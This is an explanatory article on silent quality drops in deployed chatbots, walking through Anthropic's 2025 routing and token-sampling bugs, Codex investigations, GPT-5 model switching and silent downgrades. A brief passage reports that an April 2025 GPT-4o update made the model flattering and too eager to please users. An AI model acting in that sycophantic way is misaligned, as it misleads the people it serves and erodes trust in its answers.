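# Silent quality degradations in served AI chatbots, and what the postmortems show

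## How a chatbot can get worse without an error

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is an online service built around a large language model. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's message and the model's answer.

A silent degradation is a drop in the quality of a deployed model's answers that produces no error, crash or outage signal. Replies still arrive on time and read well, but more of them than last month contain code that fails or advice that doesn't account for something the user wrote ten minutes earlier. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published accounts of four such episodes from 2025 and 2026, and these accounts provide much of the public evidence.

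A chatbot can get worse without a change in its version number. Claude Opus 4.1 did so for 56.5 hours in August 2025, after a faulty upgrade of the software that runs it. Writing about the incident in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the developer and blogger Willison notes that Anthropic has in the past stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing its version number.

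### From message to answer

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to fix a bug. Claude Code, like OpenAI's Codex, is a harness, the program around a model. It sends the model the conversation so far, a list of tools the model may call, and some settings. Before the user's messages, it places the system prompt, which contains the provider's instructions. One setting in Claude Code is the effort level, which governs how long the model reasons before answering. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, longer reasoning generally gives better output, but it makes the user wait longer and uses more of their usage allowance.

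Engineers can change any of this without retraining the model. They can reword the system prompt, raise or lower the default effort, or shorten the history. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, describes how Codex shortens the history through a step OpenAI calls compaction. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window (the limit on how much text the model can take in at once), the harness prompts the model for a summary and replaces the conversation with it.

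A provider can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone by editing only the system prompt. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please its users. OpenAI first responded by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The next day it began a rollback to the older model, which took about 24 hours.

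The harness sends the request to an endpoint, the network address where a provider serves a particular model. Software there converts the request into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and produces. At OpenAI, a layer called the Responses API does this and also parses the model's output tokens into a form that applications can use. When the Codex team compared the raw tokens from several months of software versions, it found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools. The team concluded that they did no harm, but Codex users could not have seen them.

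A router then picks a server. Two identical requests can go to different kinds of machine, because large providers keep several pools of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three kinds of chip that run Claude: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, and Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Servers also differ in configuration, and some accept much longer inputs. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so a follow-up message will probably go to the server that handled the previous one. A fault in one pool can therefore affect some users repeatedly and others not at all. Engineers can change the routing rules, each pool's share of traffic and the mix of hardware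 without changing the model's weights.

The server then runs inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the company splits each across tens of chips or more. The chips compute with limited precision, using 16-bit numbers in some operations and 32-bit numbers in others. A compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) can change which precision an operation uses, so the same weights can yield slightly different results. The model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

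Sampling is the choice of the next token from those probabilities. Anthropic uses a common method, top-p sampling, which adds up the probabilities from the largest down until the sum reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the remaining tokens. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.095 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the first three add up to 0.995, so the software discards the fourth and draws at random among those three. A second setting, temperature, controls how much chance enters the draw; at zero, the software should always choose the most probable token. Some products, including Codex, also constrain the draw so that the output fits a required format. The threshold, the temperature, the constraints and the code that implements them are all separate from the model's weights.

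The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and this repeats until the answer is complete. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, each conditioned on everything before it, including any earlier mistake. The finished tokens then go back through the interface to the harness, which displays them or acts on them. If the model proposes a file edit, Codex tries to apply it. If the edit is malformed, the harness prompts the model to try again, so a single task can go through the whole process many times.

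This path can vary in a very large number of ways. During its 2025 investigation, the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags would allow more than a billion billion combinations.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that the learning code is a small fraction of a real machine-learning system, and that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Later studies of deployed systems found the same pattern, according to the literature review in *The Deployment Wall* (2026).

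### Why ordinary monitoring records a success

Engineers monitor large online services with automatic measurements. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance from its reliability engineers, recommends measuring, above all, latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests come in), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). A chatbot can give a fluent wrong answer without affecting any of these measurements. The server still returns HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and the response time is normal, or shorter if the model has reasoned less. Uptime, the share of time the service responds at all, stays at 100 per cent.

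Google's engineers count a success code with the wrong content as an implicit error, and say that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system as a user would, can detect it. Such a test is simple for an ordinary website, because it can fetch a page and compare it with the expected content. A chatbot has no such reference copy. Two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and the same prompt can produce different text each time because sampling involves chance. Somebody has to judge whether an answer is good, and one bad answer proves little about the service. Google's engineers also advise against alerting an engineer merely because "something seems a bit weird". This sensibly limits false alarms, but early complaints about a chatbot's quality tend to be just as vague.

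An ordinary fault, unlike a silent degradation, produces visible errors. On the evening of 7 November 2025, a week after the Codex team published the findings of its quality investigation, OpenAI posted a notice, *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025), reporting that requests were failing. It declared the incident resolved four hours later. OpenAI labelled the notice "degraded performance", so the word "degraded" on a status page does not by itself mean that answers got worse. In the quality investigation, by contrast, Tibo reported that response times had improved over time, even as public complaints increased.

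Quality therefore has to be measured separately. An evaluation, or eval, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems whose solutions must pass a test. OpenAI treats its evals as a proxy for how useful a model will be to its users. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Its experienced staff also try out each new model by hand.

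A canary deployment releases a change to a small share of traffic first, to catch faults early. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment together with an evaluation of the change. It resembles an A/B test, but *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives minutes or hours for a canary and sometimes days for an A/B test to gather enough data. If the canary group does badly, engineers usually return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. Both companies used several of these checks before the episodes described below.

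### Outages, new models and deliberate cuts

In an outage, requests fail or time out, and the provider's monitoring detects it. A silent degradation differs only in that the monitoring misses it. The harm to users may be smaller or larger than in an outage.

An announced replacement can also be worse than what came before. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing ability. But GPT-5.2 had a new name and a launch, so users who disliked its prose knew what had changed. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is harder to classify, because new training changed the weights but the model kept its name. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it there in May 2024. It did not proactively announce this one because it expected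 the effect to be subtle, so the change was silent for users.

In a deliberate reduction in quality, the provider knowingly serves weaker answers, perhaps to save money. Users often suspect this, and Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports such speculation from the spring of 2026. Anthropic denies it, writing in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

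One of the 2026 changes partly conflicts with that second statement. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, mainly to cut long waits, although its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium. The company made this change deliberately and openly, explaining it in a message inside the product and leaving the higher setting available. The denial holds if "models" means the weights and the machinery that runs them, but not if it means the product people used that week with the default settings. An accidental fault and a hidden cost-saving measure could look the same to anyone outside the company, and telling them apart requires the provider's internal records.

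### What a company can establish about itself

A postmortem, an established practice in software engineering, is a written account of what failed in an incident, why nobody caught it sooner and what will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists several reasons to write one, including a degradation that users can see and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem manually. Silent degradation tends to meet both conditions. Senior engineers at Google also review the draft to check whether the root cause analysis goes deep enough and the impact assessment is complete.

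Those reviewers are colleagues who can look at the records. Public readers of a postmortem from Anthropic or OpenAI can't, and neither company mentions an independent reviewer. Such a document can still establish a good deal, because only the provider knows which change went out on which day, what share of requests it affected and what the engineers reversed. Outsiders can check some details. Anthropic, for example, published excerpts of its code and gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced one of the bugs. Admissions that embarrass the company also deserve some weight, such as OpenAI's statement that launching the April 2025 update was "the wrong call".

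The postmortems are less certain about causes than about dates. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made GPT-4o more flattering. Anthropic confirmed that one of its 2025 bugs affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It believed the bug could also have affected some requests to two other models, but could not reproduce it on one of them, Sonnet 4. Postmortems also often leave out how severe the degradation was. Anthropic stated what proportion of requests went to the wrong servers in 2025 but gave no figure for how much worse the answers were.

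A company also cannot prove that it found every fault, so a report of no large issue does not rule one out. The Codex team reported on 31 October 2025 that it had found no conclusive large issue behind the complaints, only a combination of smaller ones and shifts in behaviour over time. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch claims to have traced a further fault in January 2026 to a security feature that had shipped in Codex on 1 October. The team's report does not name it. The claim is the developer's own, and it would take independent measurements to say how many users the fault affected.

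### The four episodes

The dates below come from the companies. For Codex, they are the dates of the complaints and the report, because OpenAI did not identify a single fault with a start and end date.

| Case | Part that failed | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Training update | 24–25 April 2025 (release); rollback from 28 April |
| Claude | Routing | 5 August – 4 September 2025 (first fix); last platform by 18 September |
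| Claude | Server configuration | 25 August – 2 September 2025 |
| Claude | Token selection | 25 or 26 August – 12 September 2025 (last dated rollback) |
| Codex | Several small faults, in hardware, harness and sampling | Complaints from around 15 September 2025; report on 31 October |
| Claude Code | Default effort setting | 4 March – 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | Conversation history | 26 March – 10 April 2026 |
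| Claude Code | System prompt | 16–20 April 2026 |

Even the dates are slightly uncertain. For the token-selection fault, Anthropic dates the deployment to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier company notice that dates the end of what appears to be the same fault to 5 September. That is a day after the rollback for Haiku 3.5 and a week before the rollback for Opus 3, which followed further user reports.

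## Requests sent to the wrong servers

The earliest of Anthropic's 2025 faults was a routing error. The company was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token context window and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, and the affected users got worse answers. The error initially affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

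A server configured for very long inputs can also process short ones, so the misrouted requests caused no errors. The opposite mistake would probably have been noticed much sooner, because a very long request would have exceeded an ordinary server's limit and failed.

On 29 August, Anthropic's engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads requests over its servers (load balancing). The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went there, twenty times the original share. Anthropic says that about 30 per cent of the Claude Code users who made requests "during this period" had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, but it does not make clear whether the period began on 5 or 29 August.

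Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic from 12 August. On Google's Vertex AI, the share stayed below 0.0004 per cent, or four requests in a million, between 27 August and 16 September. Two people using the same model in the same week could therefore have seen different quality, depending on whether they reached it through Anthropic or Google.

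On 4 September, Anthropic began deploying a fix that directs short and long requests to the correct servers. In *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, the company declared the fault resolved shortly after midnight UTC on 9 September. But according to its later postmortem, the rollout finished on 16 September for Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, and on 18 September for Bedrock. Some misrouting may therefore have continued for a week or more after the 9 September announcement. Anthropic also wrote in the log that the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which fits 0.8 per cent better than 16 per cent.

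Anthropic does not explain why the million-token servers gave worse answers to short requests. Those servers may have used different settings, software, or weights. Without that explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether those servers also did worse on the long requests they were meant for.

### Sticky routing and its arithmetic

Even if only 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, a user who sends many requests is likely to be affected at least once. Suppose the router picks a server independently for each request, with probability p of picking a wrong one. The chance that all of a user's n requests go to the right servers is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes to a wrong server is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.8 per cent, this chance reaches 30 per cent after 45 requests and 80 per cent after 200. With p at 16 per cent, it is 29.4 per cent after two requests.

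Claude Code can send many requests during one task. If each request had been routed independently, most regular users would have had at least one sent to the wrong server in August. The 30 per cent Anthropic reports looks low by comparison. Sticky routing, which tends to keep a user on the same server, could explain this, but the evidence is weak because many of the users counted may have sent only a few requests.

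Stickiness changes how misrouted requests are distributed among users, even if their total stays the same. If 1,000 users each hold five conversations of 20 requests, they send 100,000 requests. For this example, the table gives the expected number of users with at least one misrouted request and the average number of misrouted requests per affected user.

| When the router picks a server | 0.8% misrouted | 16% misrouted |
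|---|---|---|
| For every request | 552 users, 1.4 requests each | Practically all 1,000 users, 16 requests each |
| Once per conversation | 39 users, 20 requests each | 582 users, 28 requests each |
| Once per user | 8 users, 100 requests each | 160 users, 100 requests each |

Anthropic does not disclose how strongly its routing favoured the same server, so its real system could fall anywhere between the first row and the last. At 0.8 per cent, more than half the users in the first row get an occasional odd answer, which most of them would attribute to chance. In the second row, a whole conversation goes badly for 39 people, while the other 961 notice nothing. Those 39 will complain loudly, but nearly everyone they ask will say the model is fine. One of them might also start a new conversation, reach a correctly configured server and conclude that the original prompt was at fault.

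After 29 August, many more users had problems while others saw normal performance. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as "confusing and contradictory".

### Three faults at the same time

By then two other faults, both in how the servers chose tokens, had added to the confusion.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Short Sonnet 4 requests start going to million-token servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers starts to corrupt some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
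| 25 or 26 August | New token-selection code triggers a compiler bug, later confirmed for Haiku 3.5 |
| 28 August | The corruption ends on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 |
| 29 August | The load-balancing change increases the misrouting, and complaints spike |
| 31 August | Misrouting peaks at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration, which ends the corruption on Sonnet 4 |
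| 4 September | Anthropic starts to deploy the routing fix and rolls back the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic rolls back that code for Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| 18 September | The routing fix is complete on Bedrock |

In the last days of August, someone using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic was exposed to two confirmed faults and possibly the third. A user who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 on 26 August could have received the corrupted answers. A Bedrock customer could encounter only the routing fault, because the other two never affected outside platforms.

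Anthropic also needed time to tell the faults apart. Its incident log listed two on 9 September, and its postmortem eight days later described three. The fault missing from the log appears to be the misconfiguration, which engineers had already reversed on 2 September.

Some engineers outside Anthropic blamed the number of hardware platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of running on three kinds of chip was worth the problems it caused customers. That question is fair for the two token-selection faults, which arose on TPUs. But a routing fault requires only two groups of servers that answer differently, and a provider with one kind of chip can easily have two such groups. OpenAI had a comparable failure two days after Anthropic's began.

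### GPT-5's model switcher

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a collection of models, and an automatic switcher chooses which one handles each message. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. The switcher broke on the first day. On 8 August, Altman admitted that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) explains that some queries that needed the reasoning model never reached it. Users meanwhile posted examples of GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

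Altman acknowledged the failure within a day, while Anthropic took about a month to announce its own. But he gave far less detail than Anthropic did. He did not say in his statement how many messages went to the wrong model, for how many hours, or what broke.

It is also hard to say how much of the disappointment the switcher caused. GPT-5 was new, so users had no earlier period of normal service to compare with the day the switcher failed. Axios judged that the version without reasoning was not much of an advance even when everything worked. In the same message, Altman also announced a change to the "decision boundary", the rule the switcher uses to choose a model for each message. He expected this to give people the right model more often, which implies that the switcher had been choosing badly for some messages even while it was working. A user would get a quick, shallow answer to a question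 that deserved more thought whether the switcher was broken or working but choosing badly.

Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering a given query.

### A mini model under a Pro label

In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, some of the company's highest-paying customers published the technical data their browsers received with each answer. They had selected GPT-5.6 Pro, and the data listed it as the requested model, but the "resolved" model was GPT-5.5-mini, which is smaller and weaker. The screen still showed Pro, with no notice of a limit. Two of the subscribers had first reported the problem to OpenAI support on 10 July.

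One subscriber gave ChatGPT the same difficult prompt at five settings and had the answers ranked blind. Pro came last, below Instant. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the technical data.

OpenAI seems to have confirmed part of this. In *August 26 Update*, another Pro subscriber reported that the company had acknowledged a regression (a fault introduced by a change) that unintentionally moved about 3 per cent of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini, and had said it was fixed. The figure comes from this customer's post, not from an OpenAI incident report. *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* contains some evidence of the fix. A user there saw the correct model return on the afternoon of 26 August, Shanghai time, and a reply mentioned a fix that had "helped some affected users".

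Several subscribers reported getting the mini model almost constantly for weeks, on every device. This does not fit a random fault at 3 per cent, which, spread evenly, would have given nearly every regular user an occasional weak answer. One subscriber spent $500 in a month on subscriptions for several accounts and still had the problem, yet a friend's account worked normally on the same phone for five days. This resembles the bottom row of the routing table above, where the same users are affected repeatedly, and suggests that something about the accounts triggered the switch.

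The reply that closed the first thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, supports the same conclusion. Someone writing for "our team" said that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, and that these limits would not stop completely, but declined to give details of the checks. One user had received answers from a mini model for four days before ChatGPT displayed a warning about suspicious activity on the account. Most likely, a routing fault and a security measure affected users in the same weeks, and OpenAI repaired the fault but kept the measure. OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the complaints each caused.

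Perplexity, an AI search company, had a similar problem. According to remio, a software vendor's blog, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, attributed complaints about substituted models to an engineering bug. In the same explanation, he said that Perplexity sometimes uses fallback models, for example during peak demand.

### Switching by design

Providers also move users to a smaller model on purpose, most often because they have used up a quota. ConductAtlas' *Mini Model Fallback Upon Usage Limit Exhaustion* quotes such a rule from the GPT-5 documentation, under which a mini version of each model takes over once a user reaches the limit. ChatGPT announces the switch in at least some cases. In *Why is ChatGPT Pro temporarily limited on my account?*, a subscriber quotes a notice that responses would use "a less powerful model" until 1 May 2026. For two older models, o3 and o4-mini,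 an OpenAI help page describes a pop-up at the limit, after which the user can no longer select the model.

OpenAI has since dropped the practice in some products. According to its release notes for 9 September 2026 (*ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, 2026, Hungarian edition), it no longer automatically moves Plus and Pro subscribers to a smaller voice model when they reach a Voice limit. Under OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, a user who reaches a limit can wait, use a saved reset or, on some accounts, continue with credits.

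OpenAI is vaguer about switches unrelated to quotas. Its *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious logins, possible breaches of the terms of service and recent subscription changes as reasons for limited access, and in some cases calls the result a "temporary downgrade". It says only that users "may" receive a notification. For a user who doesn't receive one, the downgrade is a silent degradation, even if the system is working as intended.

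The subject of a message can also trigger a switch to another model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could send sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua's *OpenAI відповіла, чому "тупішає" ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system made the choice separately for each message and ChatGPT would tell users about it. One user complained that merely writing about being tired and wanting a rest had triggered the switch. OpenAI meant the switch to produce more careful answers, but some users took it for a decline in quality.

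OpenAI began rerouting some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, before the notices to users were ready. It uses automated classifiers to detect signs of hacking and sends the traffic flagged as risky to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at such work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* concedes that the classifiers may flag legitimate requests, and that some checks applied to whole accounts rather than single requests. When OpenAI wrote that page, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about the rerouting, and the other versions were to follow within days. Until they did, a programmer with a harmless request could get an answer from GPT-5.2 without being told.

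## Errors in choosing the next token

Even a correctly routed request can get a worse answer if the server's software picks the wrong tokens. Two of Anthropic's three faults in the summer of 2025 caused this kind of error. One sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. The other gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai words appeared in English answers. OpenAI had a more dramatic failure in February 2024, when ChatGPT wrote gibberish for several hours.

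### From scores to a token

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and stores another list of the same length for each token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists item by item, sums the products and adds a fixed adjustment for that token.

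Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support program that is handling a refund request and has only four possible tokens. "Look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. These scores are not probabilities, since one is negative and they do not add up to 1. The softmax function converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

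Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to 19.13, so looking up the order has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7 per cent. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores:

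| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token, and a high one makes the others more likely to be chosen. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that no single value is correct and that developers usually find a suitable one by experiment. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero, and most software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

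Always taking that token makes the output repeatable, but it can also make the text repetitive. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely. Chatbots therefore usually choose tokens at random. The software generates a number between 0 and 1, and the range it falls in determines the choice. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", and one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects "escalate the case".

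Sampling from the full vocabulary would occasionally pick one of the many thousands of very improbable tokens, often enough to matter in a long answer. Two common methods remove these tokens before the draw. One of them, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k set to 2, the support program keeps "look up" and "escalate", and the software rescales their probabilities to 75.9 and 24.1 per cent so that they again add up to 100, a step called renormalisation.

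Top-p sampling instead adds tokens, most likely first, until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.95, the support program keeps three tokens, which total 98.1 per cent, and the software rescales their probabilities to 64.9, 20.6 and 14.5 per cent.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced top-p because no fixed k suits every sentence. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, and a large k would let in wrong answers. After "My favourite animal is the", dozens of tokens are reasonable, and a small k would exclude most of them. With top-p, the number of candidates grows or shrinks depending on how widely the probability is spread.

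### Sorting across many chips

Top-p sampling requires ranking the most probable tokens. This is harder when the model is split over tens of chips, as Anthropic's models are, because each chip calculates probabilities for only some of the tokens. Suppose one chip holds tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05, a second chip holds 0.30 and 0.15, and p is 0.90. The correct candidates are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, but the first chip's values alone are not enough to rule out its 0.05 token. The chips have to exchange values and merge them into one ranking, called a distributed sort, for every token the model generates.

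Sorting is also a poor fit for these chips. Matrix multiplication units make up more than 95 per cent of a TPU's computing capacity, but they don't help with comparing numbers. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a related task, selecting the largest 2 per cent of the values inside a model during training. Exact selection took 27 times as long as the multiplication that produced the values on a TPU, and 4.8 times as long on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

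Anthropic used a faster, approximate method from Google. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for similarity search, which means finding the items in a database that most resemble a query. The method divides the values among many bins, keeps only the largest value in each bin, and sorts the values it kept. It loses a value whenever a larger one happens to be in the same bin.

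The number of bins determines how often this happens. To find the top k values with an average success rate of r, the method needs roughly (k − 1) / (1 − r) bins. In JAX, the programming library that offers the method for TPUs, the documented default for r is 95 per cent, so finding the top 100 tokens takes about 1,980 bins.

The tokens lost are mainly the least probable candidates. If the tokens are spread over the bins at random, the second most probable token has a 1 in 1,980 chance of sharing a bin with the most probable one. The hundredth has about a 5 per cent chance of sharing a bin with at least one of the 99 tokens ranked above it. The most probable token always has the largest value in its bin, so a correct version of the method can never lose it. Anthropic accepted the approximation because an occasional error among the least probable tokens should not affect quality.

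### How a repair exposed a second bug

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Choosing any other token at that setting is an error. Engineers deployed a workaround for that setting but did not identify the cause until August 2025.

The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The part of the TPU that handles these values works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format, so the compiler can save time by running some operations in fp32, which a compiler setting allows by default. As a result, two operations that should have picked the same token as most probable sometimes picked different ones, and the most probable token could disappear from the candidates.

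Rounding to bf16 can erase a small difference between two tokens' probabilities. A bf16 number has only seven bits for its fraction. A tutorial from PyTorch, another machine-learning library, shows that the next bf16 number after 1 is 1.0078125, and anything in between rounds to one of the two. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the steps are a quarter of that size, about 0.00195. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3005, both round to 0.30078125. The first token loses the lead it would have in fp32, and the software might take whichever token comes first in its list.

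Suppose one part of the program calculates in fp32 that the highest probability is 0.3010, and another part keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. The most likely token's bf16 probability is 0.30078125, slightly below the cutoff, so the program discards it. The error comes from comparing values in two different formats, even though each is correct in its own.

Anthropic's engineers then rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and better handle tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic gives two dates for this deployment in its postmortem, 25 and 26 August. The 26th is more likely, because elsewhere in the postmortem Anthropic attributes its two token-selection faults to deployments on "August 25 and 26", and the other fault began on the 25th. Anthropic also gave 26 August in its incident log.

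The engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also accidentally hidden a bug in how the compiler handled the approximate top-k operation. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. It could drop the most probable token, which a correct version never does.

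The bug was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the bug printed its results but did not check them. The criticism is reasonable, but a unit test typically runs one operation in isolation, and a test would have caught this bug only with the right batch size, model configuration and surrounding code.

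Anthropic reversed the rewrite model by model, starting on 4 September, and worked with the compiler's engineers on a fix. During the investigation it also found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow. Earlier timings do not contradict this, because Samaga and colleagues timed a different and much larger selection. Anthropic switched to the exact method, moved some other operations to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

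The fix, exact top-k, also changed the output slightly because it can include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic advised that a few customers might benefit from adjusting p.

### Which models the compiler bug affected

Anthropic confirmed the bug only on Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports consistent with the bug led it to suspect that Opus 3 was also affected. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

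The company had sounded more certain earlier. In its incident log, it listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models on 9 September and wrote on 12 September that it had "identified" an impact on Opus 3. In its 17 September postmortem, it wrote only that the bug could have affected these two models. The later wording is probably more accurate, because by then the engineers had tried to reproduce the bug.

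Anthropic published no figure for how many Haiku 3.5 requests or tokens the bug affected.

### What happens when the top token is lost

Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the software drops the first by mistake. The other three add up to 0.50, so renormalisation doubles them to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The software then samples as usual and picks a token to which the model had assigned some probability. If the four tokens are adjectives in a letter, the reader will probably notice nothing wrong.

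The damage can be much greater where only one token is right. Suppose a line of code needs a closing bracket, to which the model gives a probability of 0.98, with 0.015 and 0.005 for two other tokens. If the software drops the bracket from the candidates, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the code will probably fail. A digit in a calculation or the name of a variable is just as vulnerable.

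In a harness, the wrong token can also start the wrong action. If an error removes "look up the order" from the support program's options at a temperature of 1, the program escalates the case 56 per cent of the time, asks for clarification 39 per cent of the time and denies the request 5 per cent of the time. The customer gets a coherent reply in every case, even though the program has not checked the order.

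A rare fault can affect many answers, because the model draws hundreds of tokens for each one. Suppose the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting each token, independently of the others. The chance that a 500-token answer contains no affected tokens is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the fault would affect about 39 per cent of such answers. It would affect more than 99 per cent of coding tasks that run to 5,000 tokens.

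Many of these answers would be no worse, because when the most likely token has a probability of 0.50, a normal draw would choose a different one half the time anyway. Anthropic's bug depended on batch size and model configuration, so its errors were probably not independent from token to token. They may have been concentrated in fewer answers, with more errors in each.

### Foreign characters in English answers

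The other token-selection fault began on 25 August 2025, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in that context. A few users who asked a question in English found "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. Others received Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors.

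This fault damaged the probabilities, so any token in the vocabulary could become a leading candidate. Top-p sampling does not protect against this because it removes only tokens with low probabilities. The compiler bug had a milder effect because it dropped the leading token and left the next candidates, which were usually sensible.

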